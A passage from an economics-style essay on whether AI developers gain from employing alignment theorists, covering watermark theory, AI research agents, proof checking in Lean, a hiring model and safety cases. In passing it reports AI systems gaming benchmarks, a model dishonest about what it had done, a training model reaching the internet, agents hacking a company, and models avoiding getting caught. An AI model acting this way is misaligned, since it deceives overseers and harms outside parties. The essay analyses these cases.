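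OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026. It had already been marking images and audio, and an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) extended this to text in the European Union. Its text watermark, textGrain, will be on by default only for eligible output there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cited the EU AI Act as their reason. The law also weakened the commercial objection to watermarks, since customers in Europe who dislike them can no longer avoid them by switching to another large provider.

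This history closely fits Arrow's argument about spillovers. OpenAI paid for the research, but two of its rivals put versions of the scheme into products first. Aaronson never published a paper on it, but he gave many talks about it, including one at Anthropic. Neither Google nor Anthropic needed to employ him, and by 2026 Anthropic could start from a method that Google had published and tested. Anthropic's article does not name the people who adapted that method. The idea was also fairly easy to absorb, because a company can test it within hours by running the detector on marked and unmarked text.

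The watermark is also a weak test case because it isn't alignment theory in the sense used here. It helps people find out where a text came from, but doesn't help make a model pursue the goals its developer intended. It does show that a theorist's result can reach a product, and that its release may be delayed four years for a reason unrelated to theory.

### New watermark theory from inside and outside

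OpenAI's current watermark, textGrain, draws on published research as well as Aaronson's scheme. In his original method, the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same choice, so a user who repeats a prompt can get the same answer. In textGrain, the key controls only part of the randomness, and the rest stays fresh. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes it as combining Aaronson's approach with the "red-green" watermark, which uses the key to sort the vocabulary into groups. OpenAI's technical report also builds on earlier work in optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. This is the clearest case of published theory contributing to a deployed OpenAI system, although the theory is again about watermarks.

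Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the watermark detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter of the text cut it to 17%.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee of the University of Pennsylvania examined how much editing any detector could tolerate. They assume that the marked share of an *n*-token text is about *n* to the power −*p*, and that the chance of the model choosing a token other than the most likely one is about *n* to the power −*q*. They prove that if the number of columns in textGrain's internal table is fixed, detection is possible in very long texts when *p* + *q* is below ½. For Aaronson's scheme, the condition is that 2*p* + *q* is below 1, which is easier to meet.

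In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's most likely token has a 90% chance at each step, *q* is ¼. Ignoring constants the theory doesn't specify, a detector for textGrain then needs about 10% of the marked tokens to survive editing, while a detector for Aaronson's scheme needs about 3%. textGrain does worse because its table has a fixed size. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct an example in which another scheme keeps the same amount of fresh randomness and remains detectable. They also propose a new detector that matches or beats the limits of the existing one and needs no additional information about the model.

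Someone at OpenAI now has to decide whether to act on this. The proofs assume that the system draws its groups and pseudo-random numbers independently at every step. But textGrain derives them from the key and the preceding words, so a repeated phrase can produce the same numbers again unless the system treats repeats separately. Phrases often repeat in computer code. As with the hypothetical grader, someone has to judge whether the repeats matter enough to change the conclusion, which takes knowledge of both the proof and the deployed system.

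Researchers at Meta found a problem of this kind in their own watermark. Companies often speed up a large model by letting a small one draft several tokens, which the large one then accepts or replaces. The replacement tokens can lose part of the watermark. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a property of the exponential distribution that lets the system reuse what is left of its random numbers after a draft. In Meta's own tests with this kind of drafting, the new scheme caught 22 percentage points more 200-token answers than textGrain. The paper combines proofs with constraints that arise when a company serves a model to many users. It supports Vyssotsky's old argument that researchers inside a firm notice problems that outsiders have less reason to work on.

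### How far these cases can be trusted

Counting citations across the whole field would misjudge uptake in these cases. Aaronson's idea has influenced several developers' products, but he has no paper on it for a database to count. Debate is often cited, but there is no clear record of its deployment. Measuring co-authorship, as Cockburn and Henderson did for drug companies, would show a strong link between Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute in the prover-estimator paper, but that link exists partly because Irving used to work at Google DeepMind. A useful count would have to record what developers changed after reading a result, which they rarely publish.

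The sample is also small and biased towards success, since developers rarely announce the methods they drop or the theorems they overlook. The cases are not independent, because Irving, Christiano and Kirchner appear in several of them and all three worked at OpenAI. Two of the four ideas began at OpenAI, so they are as much examples of theory spreading from a developer as of a developer adopting outside theory.

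None of the cases clearly shows an in-house theorist taking an outsider's alignment theorem and using it to change a deployed model. The nearest examples are mixed. OpenAI's experimenters used prover-verifier games without a theorist in the lead, and Anthropic adopted a watermark that another developer had already turned into a published, tested method. Both ideas were easy to check once somebody had built them. Debate is harder to check, and the people who made progress on it inside Google DeepMind were theorists.

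## Could a developer use outside theory without employing theorists?

OpenAI's experimenters took up prover-verifier games without a theorist in the lead, so a developer might hope to do without theorists altogether. It could hire them only when a result matters, ask consultants, rely on experimental researchers who also read theory, wait for somebody else to turn theorems into tested code, or have AI models read the theory. Cohen and Levinthal gave reasons to doubt most of these options, though they wrote long before AI models could do such reading.

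### Why absorptive capacity is hard to buy

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity quickly, because newcomers lack knowledge specific to the firm. At an AI developer, this knowledge might include which graders colleagues distrust and which teams would have to agree to a change in a training run. They cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found that new technical staff took considerable time to fit into a firm, particularly those who worked on products and production processes. Vyssotsky defended Bell Laboratories on similar grounds.

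Hiring one good gatekeeper may not be enough either, because the gatekeeper's colleagues need some background of their own to follow the explanations. When a field moves fast, nobody can predict which part of the firm will need a result. For example, a proof about graders may matter most to a team that trains models to find security flaws, and the gatekeeper may not know what that team is doing. In these conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of employees to outside work.

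A shared technical language speeds up a group's work, but it can also make ideas expressed in other terms harder to take in, and the group may eventually reject ideas because they come from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal suggest this may explain Katz and Allen's finding that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer they stay together. A team that discusses everything in terms of benchmark scores might dismiss a theorem that comes without one. In-house theorists could do the same, since a group that has spent five years on debate may have little patience for singular learning theory.

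Lockout happens in two steps. A firm that stops investing in a field can no longer recognize when the field has become useful, so its opinion of the field stays low. If it later changes its mind, it has to learn everything it skipped, which costs more than keeping up would have. Each decision may be sensible given what the firm knew at the time. Alignment theory is a small field whose researchers argue in public, so a developer will probably hear about any major result and is more likely to misjudge it than to miss it.

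### Five substitutes

The ratings below are judgements about how well each substitute could perform the three steps of absorption.

| Substitute | Recognise | Assimilate | Apply | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists hired when a result matters | Poor | Good | Poor at first | An employee's access, and time with the teams concerned |
| Consultants and visiting academics | Fair if they visit regularly | Good | Poor | Grading records and training plans |
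| Experimental researchers who read theory | Fair | Fair | Good | They already have it |
| Intermediaries that produce tested code | Fair | Good | Fair | None for general code, but details of the developer's set-up for anything tailored |
| AI models | Good at finding, weaker at judging | Good for explicit proofs | Good where a score measures success | Potentially everything, inside the developer's own systems |

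A developer can hire theorists when a result matters only if somebody already knows that it matters. This can work for a famous breakthrough, but nobody in the hypothetical case would have hired theorists because of the asymmetric grader, since nobody knew there was a problem. The delays Lee and Allen describe may not always apply, since Aaronson devised his watermark at OpenAI while he was only visiting. However, he needed to know little about the company beyond how its models choose words, whereas someone who had to judge a developer's graders would need much longer to learn enough about them.

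Consultants can provide expertise that no developer would keep on staff. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. The company consulted Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the computer scientists who proposed it, and Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. They also asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish.

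These reviewers could do their work from the proof and the data behind it. A consultant on an alignment theorem would also need to see how the developer's graders fail and what it plans to train next, which are commercial secrets. Consultants also mostly answer the questions a client asks. Suppose a developer's safety argument assumed that a model could not solve some problem in a reasonable time, and that assumption depended on the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of papers rely on. Someone would have to notice the connection, but a consultant hired for another purpose wouldn't know that the safety argument existed.

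The choice of consultant also matters. OpenAI's own advisory panel on mathematics recommended that AI companies not give selected individuals early access to results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's reasons as unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation. A developer that showed its grading records to one friendly professor could borrow the professor's reputation in the same way, and outsiders couldn't check the professor's verdict.

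Cohen and Levinthal thought that some people had to know both the outside field and the firm, and experimental researchers who read theory come closest to this. They pointed to Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years, and concluded that superficial breadth does not help. Similarly, a developer could send an experimenter to a theory group for a year. That person would probably spot the asymmetric grader, but might not be able to tell whether a proof about debate still works under a weaker stability condition. A developer with only a few such people is also vulnerable if they leave. Kirchner, who tested Aaronson's watermark at OpenAI, now works at Anthropic, where he co-authored *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

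An intermediary avoids the problem of secrecy, because a developer can download its code and run it without disclosing anything. Google in effect acted as an intermediary for Anthropic when it published a tested watermark. For the hypothetical proof about honest answers, an intermediary could write a program that takes a few thousand graded examples, measures false alarms and missed flaws separately, and calculates whether the honest answer earns more. That program would have caught the bad grader even if the developer employed no theorists. It could not easily test the assumption that the model can't predict the grader's mistakes. Some results also give an intermediary nothing to build. For example, a proof that no method can achieve some goal is useful only to someone who knows that the developer was relying on such a method.

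### AI models that find and test methods

AI models can already find published work that experts have missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 found existing solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, had not known about these solutions. The search was useful, but several OpenAI researchers wrongly announced in October 2025 that the model had solved ten open problems itself.

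Chen and colleagues had AI agents use ideas from published papers to train a model. They studied ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training a small open model with each one for about half an hour, and testing it on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it closed none of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark, even if it closed 90% of the gap on another.

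For every failure, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on each of the seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

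Two further results suggest that these agents did not need an expert to guide their reading. Starting them from a researcher's idea did not improve their scores, but removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%. However, Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

The experiment also shows that a developer can give its own AI agents an unreleased model that it would hesitate to give a visiting professor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

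For failures that benchmarks can measure, then, AI agents may already be better than a theorist at applying published methods. But these methods were mostly training recipes, and the agents tended to choose techniques that already dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, so they might well have passed over an unfamiliar theorem. The agents also needed a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research without one. Even with a score, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score by chance.

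### Research without a score

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents had no fixed score to improve. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Other AI tools found many of the same problems in their reviews, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also stopped before spending half of their budget. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a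 similar outcome.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers and newer models, which may do better. But the agents were worst at judging whether their evidence answered the question, and a developer needs much the same skill to decide whether a proof applies to its own training.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason to expect this pattern to last. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, but working out what a paper implies for a real system is fuzzy. Training a model on human ratings of fuzzy work teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people overlook. Joe Carlsmith was more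 hopeful in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He accepted that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than mathematics or experiments, but argued that automated experiments could test ways of evaluating it. Neither argument establishes how soon models will be able to judge an assumption, and a developer still needs somebody to do it in the meantime.

### What a checked proof leaves open

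AI models help most with checking proofs. They can now translate many proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. If the translation runs without errors or added assumptions, the theorem written in Lean is almost certainly true. A developer then doesn't need a theorist to search the proof for mistakes, but still needs to know that the Lean version matches the paper.

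Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a written proof and its Lean translation can differ. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. Lean's acceptance therefore did not show that the written proof was correct.

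Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One step in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. They do not claim the written proof is wrong, and Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has a smaller gap. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still enough for the refutation.

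A mathematician who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can tolerate such gaps, but a developer often can't, because it has to know exactly what the theorem assumes. Suppose the paper about honest answers had claimed that any grader would do if it was right more than half the time. An AI model translating the proof might find that the proof works only if the grader errs equally often in both directions, and add that condition to the Lean version, which Lean would accept. An engineer who read the paper and saw that a computer had verified it would use the grader that misses 30% of flaws.

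Even a perfect translation wouldn't show whether the theory's assumptions hold for the developer's grader. An AI model with access to the grading records could also check the symmetry assumption by counting the errors in each direction. The assumption about prediction would be harder for it to check, because it may share the grader's blind spots if both come from the same model family.

Asking for more opinions might not help. If ten independent reviewers each had a 20% chance of missing a problem, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. But ten copies of one model may all miss the same problems, in which case the chance stays at 20%. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about bodies of AI research, which can look like a lot of evidence but rest on one shared mistake.

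### Cheaper reading and more to read

AI models also produce theory, and can do so faster than people can sort it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A theorist who spent half a day on each manuscript would need more than a year and a half to review them all.

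Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician told Information Age, in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), that the paper on one of his favourite problems was unintelligible. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

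These manuscripts are about mathematics in general, but a developer could direct a similar AI model at alignment theory. The 1989 model's assumption that a firm's own research also builds its absorptive capacity would then be harder to defend. Researchers who spend a year on a proof learn which assumptions it needs and which approaches fail. If an AI model produces the proof in three hours, the firm has a new result but its staff have learned very little. OpenAI was in roughly this position with the exponential time hypothesis, when it had a verified proof and asked outside academics to examine and explain it.

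In the invented formula from earlier, easier reading and a larger literature can offset each other. If AI readers reduce the difficulty from 10 to 2, the gain from an eleventh unit of research falls from 2.4 units to 1.3, so the firm has less reason to employ theorists. But if AI models also double the amount of useful outside theory, the gain rises to 2.6, slightly more than at the start. The formula includes only useful knowledge and leaves out the work of sorting it from the rest. If most of the new theory is useless to the developer, the pool of useful theory hardly grows, and the main added work is finding the few papers that matter.

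An AI model can do the first sorting, and it can show every team the papers relevant to its work, which a single gatekeeper can't. This makes lockout less likely, because a developer that had ignored a field could catch up more easily. But the developer would need to check whether the model was rejecting useful papers, and it could ask a theorist to read a random sample of the rejects. If the theorist read 60 and found nothing useful, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected papers were useful. A thousand rejects could still include almost 50 useful papers. At half a day per paper, the check would take six weeks, so a visiting academic could do it, provided that the developer explained its training plans well enough for the visitor to know what would be useful.

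## Would a developer hire enough theorists for its own reasons?

Even if consultants, tested code and AI models leave some work that only an in-house theorist can do, a developer still has to decide whether that work is worth a salary. The developer pays the whole salary but may get only part of the benefit. A small model of the hiring decision illustrates how much this could reduce hiring. Its inputs are invented, so its results are not estimates for any real company.

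### A model of the hiring decision

Suppose a developer with *x* theorists uses the share *x*/(*x* + *k*) of the useful outside theory, where *k*, the difficulty of absorption, is the number of theorists it would need to use half of that theory. This is the formula from the earlier invented example, with theorists in place of units of research. A footnote by Leahy and Neary gives an equivalent formula from Stephen Martin's 2002 economic model of firms racing to innovate.

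Using all of the outside theory would be worth *V* a year to the developer, and each theorist costs *c* a year. Leaving aside anything the theorists discover themselves, the developer's yearly gain is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *k*) − *cx*

Each extra theorist adds less than the one before, because less theory remains unused. A little more theorist time adds value at the rate *Vk*/(*x* + *k*)², and the developer should keep hiring until this rate falls to *c*. Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives the best number of theorists:

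*x* = √(*Vk*/*c*) − *k*

If *V*/*c* is at most *k*, this number is zero or negative, and the developer should hire nobody, because even the first hours of a theorist's time would bring in no more than they cost.

With *V* at $50 million and *c* at $1 million, the best whole numbers are as follows.

| Difficulty (*k*) | Theorists hired | Share of theory used | Yearly gain after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
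| 1 | 6 | 86% | $36.9 million |
| 5 | 11 | 69% | $23.4 million |
| 20 | 12 | 38% | $6.8 million |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | $0 |

Hiring peaks when *k* is a quarter of *V*/*c*, here 12.5. The developer then employs 12 or 13 theorists and uses about half of the theory. Hiring rises and then falls as difficulty increases, which fits Leahy and Neary's result that the absorption motive disappears when outside work is either effortless or impossible to use. If *V*, the theory's value to the developer, doubled, the peak would move to a difficulty of 25. So if the same papers became harder to use, a developer that valued the theory more could hire more theorists while another hired fewer.

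The size of a theory team is also a poor guide to how much it achieves. The developer hires almost the same number of theorists at difficulties of 5 and 20, but gains more than three times as much at 5.

### When most of the benefit goes to others

Now suppose the difficulty is 5 and the $50 million is the value to society, of which the developer captures only a fifth. Its own *V* is then $10 million, so it hires 2 theorists, although 11 would be best for society. The 2 theorists use 29% of the theory and produce about $14 million a year in value for society, while 11 would produce about $34 million. After subtracting the theorists' pay, society is about $11 million a year worse off with 2 theorists than with 11.

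The developer has little reason to hire the right number of theorists. Its two theorists bring in $2.9 million and cost $2 million, so it gains less than $0.9 million a year from employing them. Costs the model leaves out, such as a manager's time and the computing for a few experiments, could use up that gain. These costs would matter little to a developer that captured the full $50 million.

One-fifth is a guess, and the true share may be higher for ordinary failures. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the explanation OpenAI's head of safety systems gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI lost a product release, so it would have benefited a good deal from a warning that its training would produce this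 behaviour. But ordinary testing caught the problem, and it is unclear whether any existing theorem would have predicted it.

A developer probably captures a smaller share of the benefit from preventing disasters, because courts can make it pay for harm to strangers only up to what the company owns. Thezvi similarly distinguishes damage well within OpenAI's ability to pay from damage with no such limit. The developer's share is therefore smallest where the harm would be greatest, and many alignment theorists care most about those cases.

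### How more outside theory affects hiring

Suppose outside funders pay for twice as much useful theory, so that the developer's *V* rises from $10 million to $20 million. The best number of theorists rises from about 2 to 5. The share of the literature that the developer uses rises from 29% to half, and the literature is twice as large, so the developer uses about 3.4 times as much theory as before. The larger literature accounts for a doubling, and the extra staff account for the rest.

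This result holds only if the new theory is as useful as the old and no harder to keep up with. Leahy and Neary's criticism of the 1989 equation applies here too, because *k* doesn't depend on how many papers there are. If it takes twice as many people to follow a literature twice as large, *k* rises to 10. The developer then hires 4 theorists and uses only twice as much theory. If the new papers contain nothing useful and only make the good ones harder to find, *V* stays at $10 million while *k* rises to 10, and the developer hires nobody.

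A developer that values the theory at only $4 million also hires nobody. Its first theorist would cost $1 million in salary and let it use a sixth of the theory, worth $667,000. If the amount of useful theory grew by 10%, that sixth would be worth $733,000, and the developer would still hire nobody. The amount would have to grow by half before one full-time theorist was worth her salary. Cohen and Levinthal's data could not show whether real firms face such a threshold, but the model produces one without any assumption that firms are short-sighted or badly run.

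The threshold would be higher still if a lone theorist could do very little. The formula makes the first theorist the most productive, which may be wrong if theorists need colleagues to check their reasoning. If the share used were instead *x*²/(*x*² + *k*²), which grows slowly at first, the developer that values the theory at $10 million would lose money on one or two theorists and exactly break even on five. It would have to hire a proper team or no theorists at all, and if it tried hiring just one, it would wrongly conclude that theorists were useless.

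The next table shows how other changes affect the developer that starts with a *V* of $10 million, a difficulty of 5 and a best number of 2.

| Change | Theorists hired |
|---|---|
| Each theorist costs $300,000 | 8 |
| Each theorist costs $2 million | 0 |
| Each theorist brings another benefit worth $500,000 a year | 5 |
| Engineers and AI models already use half of the theory | 0 |

The last row is relevant to the substitutes discussed earlier. They can make hiring a theorist unprofitable by doing enough of the work that the rest is worth less than a salary, even if they aren't as good as a theorist.

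### Pay, people and attention

The $1 million cost is a round number. At the hourly rate that Chen and colleagues used for safety researchers, a year of 2,000 hours would cost about $300,000, though a frontier developer may pay much more. The developer also gives up what the same person could have contributed elsewhere in the company, and a strong mathematician could probably help make models more capable. If that work were worth $2 million a year, the developer in the example would employ no theorists, even at a modest salary.

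Cost alone is unlikely to stop a large developer from hiring a few theorists. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. At that rate, OpenAI spends $10 million on monitoring for every $50 million of inference covered, enough to pay for ten of the theorists in the example.

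But the developer in the model never lacks money, and it still doesn't hire theorists when they would bring in less than they cost. A company's size matters mainly because a bigger company may lose more revenue when a training run fails or a release slips, so it gains more from someone who can prevent this.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for its behaviour) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. If each day of a pause cost $5 million, an invented figure, two theorists would cover their pay by preventing one such day every two and a half years.

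However, the September pause began after a model under training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. A network engineer would have been far more likely than a theorist to prevent that. The August pause also involved repairs to training environments. These events show that safety failures are expensive for a developer, but they give it little reason to value theory in particular.

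A decision OpenAI made in August comes closer to creating a demand for theory. The company said it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had, among other things, "more evidence of alignment". A company in that position would presumably pay well for a convincing argument that its training method was sound. But OpenAI planned to get its evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations, which suggests it expected experiments to be enough.

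Theorists may be scarcer than the money to hire them. Developers recruit from the same small field that produces the outside theory, so each hire may reduce the outside theory available to everyone. The developer bears only part of that loss, because its rivals and the public would also have used the papers the theorist would have written. This could bring the best number of in-house theorists for society below 11, and closer to the number the developer would hire for its own reasons.

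### What rivals gain

Rivals benefit when a developer publishes its theorists' discoveries, but they benefit less from what those theorists learn by absorbing outside work. If a theorist uses an outside paper to find that the developer's grader errs unevenly, a rival with a different grader learns little. The general lesson about uneven errors would help the rival, but it was already in the paper. The benefit to rivals is therefore a weaker reason to avoid hiring theorists to absorb outside work than to avoid hiring them to make discoveries.

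Competition also makes an in-house theorist less valuable to a developer. A theorist who finds that a training method is unsafe gives the developer a reason to delay, and rivals can catch up during the delay. If the developer would carry on regardless, the warning is worth nothing to it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from Greece, OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

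OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, therefore propose common standards that would require every company to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a given level of capability. In the model, this would raise *V*, because a developer could act on a theorist's warning without falling behind less careful competitors. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. Its benefit to theorists is also limited, because OpenAI wants the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can monitor what the models do, a question developers mostly study by experiment.

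### Why a developer might misjudge the value

The model assumes that the developer knows *V*, but Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm with little absorptive capacity may not see the value of having more. Suppose the theory is worth $10 million to a developer that believes it is worth $4 million. The developer hires nobody, so it has nobody who might correct the mistake. A developer that makes the opposite mistake and hires eleven theorists pays $11 million a year for $6.9 million of benefit, and its finance department may eventually notice the loss. A developer is probably less likely to notice that it has hired too few.

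Cohen and Levinthal also distinguish between absorptive capacity that a firm gains as a byproduct of routine work and capacity that it has to build on purpose. A firm's ordinary research prepares it well enough to use outside knowledge that is close to what it already does. To use more distant knowledge, the firm has to give up some current output so that its technical staff can learn it, and it may be reluctant to do this for a benefit it can't measure.

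Some researchers who already train a developer's models with AI graders will pick up part of the theory of supervising stronger systems through their normal work, but few will learn algebraic geometry or the mathematics of idealised agents that way. A developer is therefore most likely to overlook the need for theorists in singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry, and in agent foundations, which studies idealised agents. Agent foundations may also be too difficult for one or two theorists to make useful, in which case the developer loses little by overlooking it for now.

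Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm's absorptive capacity affects whether it looks for new technology before it needs it or waits until something goes wrong. They give Hewlett-Packard and Sony as examples of firms with high capacity, which notice new opportunities and set their goals accordingly. Firms with low capacity respond to failures in measures such as profit or market share. Both habits reinforce themselves. For example, a firm that rarely looks outside doesn't learn what it could have aimed for.

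OpenAI's safety changes in 2026 partly fit the second pattern. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. Waiting for failures works reasonably well when they are visible and the company can recover from them, as OpenAI did, but it works badly when a model has learned to avoid getting caught, because nothing appears to go wrong. Christiano and Irving think developers might need theory for that kind of failure, and a developer that only reacts would start looking for theorists too late.

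### Recruitment, reputation and regulation

A developer can have other reasons to hire theorists, and these have the same effect in the model as a lower salary. If a theorist brings other benefits worth $500,000 a year, the net cost of employing them falls from $1 million to $500,000, and the developer in the example hires 5 theorists instead of 2. These benefits might include the theorist's own discoveries or easier recruitment of other researchers. Theorists may also accept less pay for interesting work, as Scott Stern found among researchers in general.

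A developer can hire theorists for these reasons and still absorb little outside theory. If it wants them to attract recruits, it will favour people with famous papers and let them write more. They may have little time to ask how a grader fails, and their managers will have no particular reason to make them. The developer would have a larger theory team than absorption alone could justify, but the team might absorb no more than two people dedicated to that work would.

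Reputation is a weaker motive for employing theorists because a developer can improve its reputation without employing them. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, for example, could have paid several theorists for a year, but it supports people who work elsewhere. Concern for reputation did not stop OpenAI from dissolving its Superalignment team less than a year after creating it.

Regulation could have a stronger effect if it made developers pay for more of the harm they cause or justify their training methods in detail. The laws that OpenAI (2026) discusses in its Frontier Governance Framework seem to require less. OpenAI explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and adds that some of its internal practices already go beyond current legal requirements. If a company can comply largely by describing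 what it already does, the law gives it little reason to hire theorists.

### Safety cases as a source of demand

A safety case could change this, because it is an argument and someone has to check whether its conclusion follows. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

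In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

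卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes the review process. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes up both in a dissent. The team responsible for the training has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the claims.

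Someone who writes a dissent has almost the same job as the theorist in the hypothetical case. Suppose a developer argues in its safety case that a training run rewards honest answers, citing the outside proof and the grader's accuracy. A good dissenter would point out that this grader's errors are too uneven for the proof to apply. Without the requirement, perhaps nobody would have written the argument down, and a theorist would have had nothing definite to object to.

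The guidelines also require OpenAI to prepare to pause all affected training if a new problem might invalidate a safety case. Their example is a security weakness, but a new theorem could also invalidate an argument about rewards. Someone would have to follow outside theory and remember which safety cases it bears on, which is what a gatekeeper does. However, a team that wants to finish its training run has a reason not to look hard for such theorems, because finding one could pause the run.

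Most of the requirements call for skills other than theory. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of training data, tests of the isolated environments where agents run, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Engineers and experimenters can do nearly all of this. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't require an argument about how a model will behave once customers use it.

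Thezvi praises the guidelines but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system, partly because they work through a list of known risks. A developer can address every risk on the list without showing that the list is complete. If reviewers demanded a reason to think it was complete, they would be asking for something closer to theory, which theorists may not be able to supply yet.

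OpenAI has since started using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. It also says that OpenAI relies heavily on security and isolated environments during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. A developer that isolates a model during training can make part of its safety case without claiming anything about what the model has learned, so that part requires less alignment theory.

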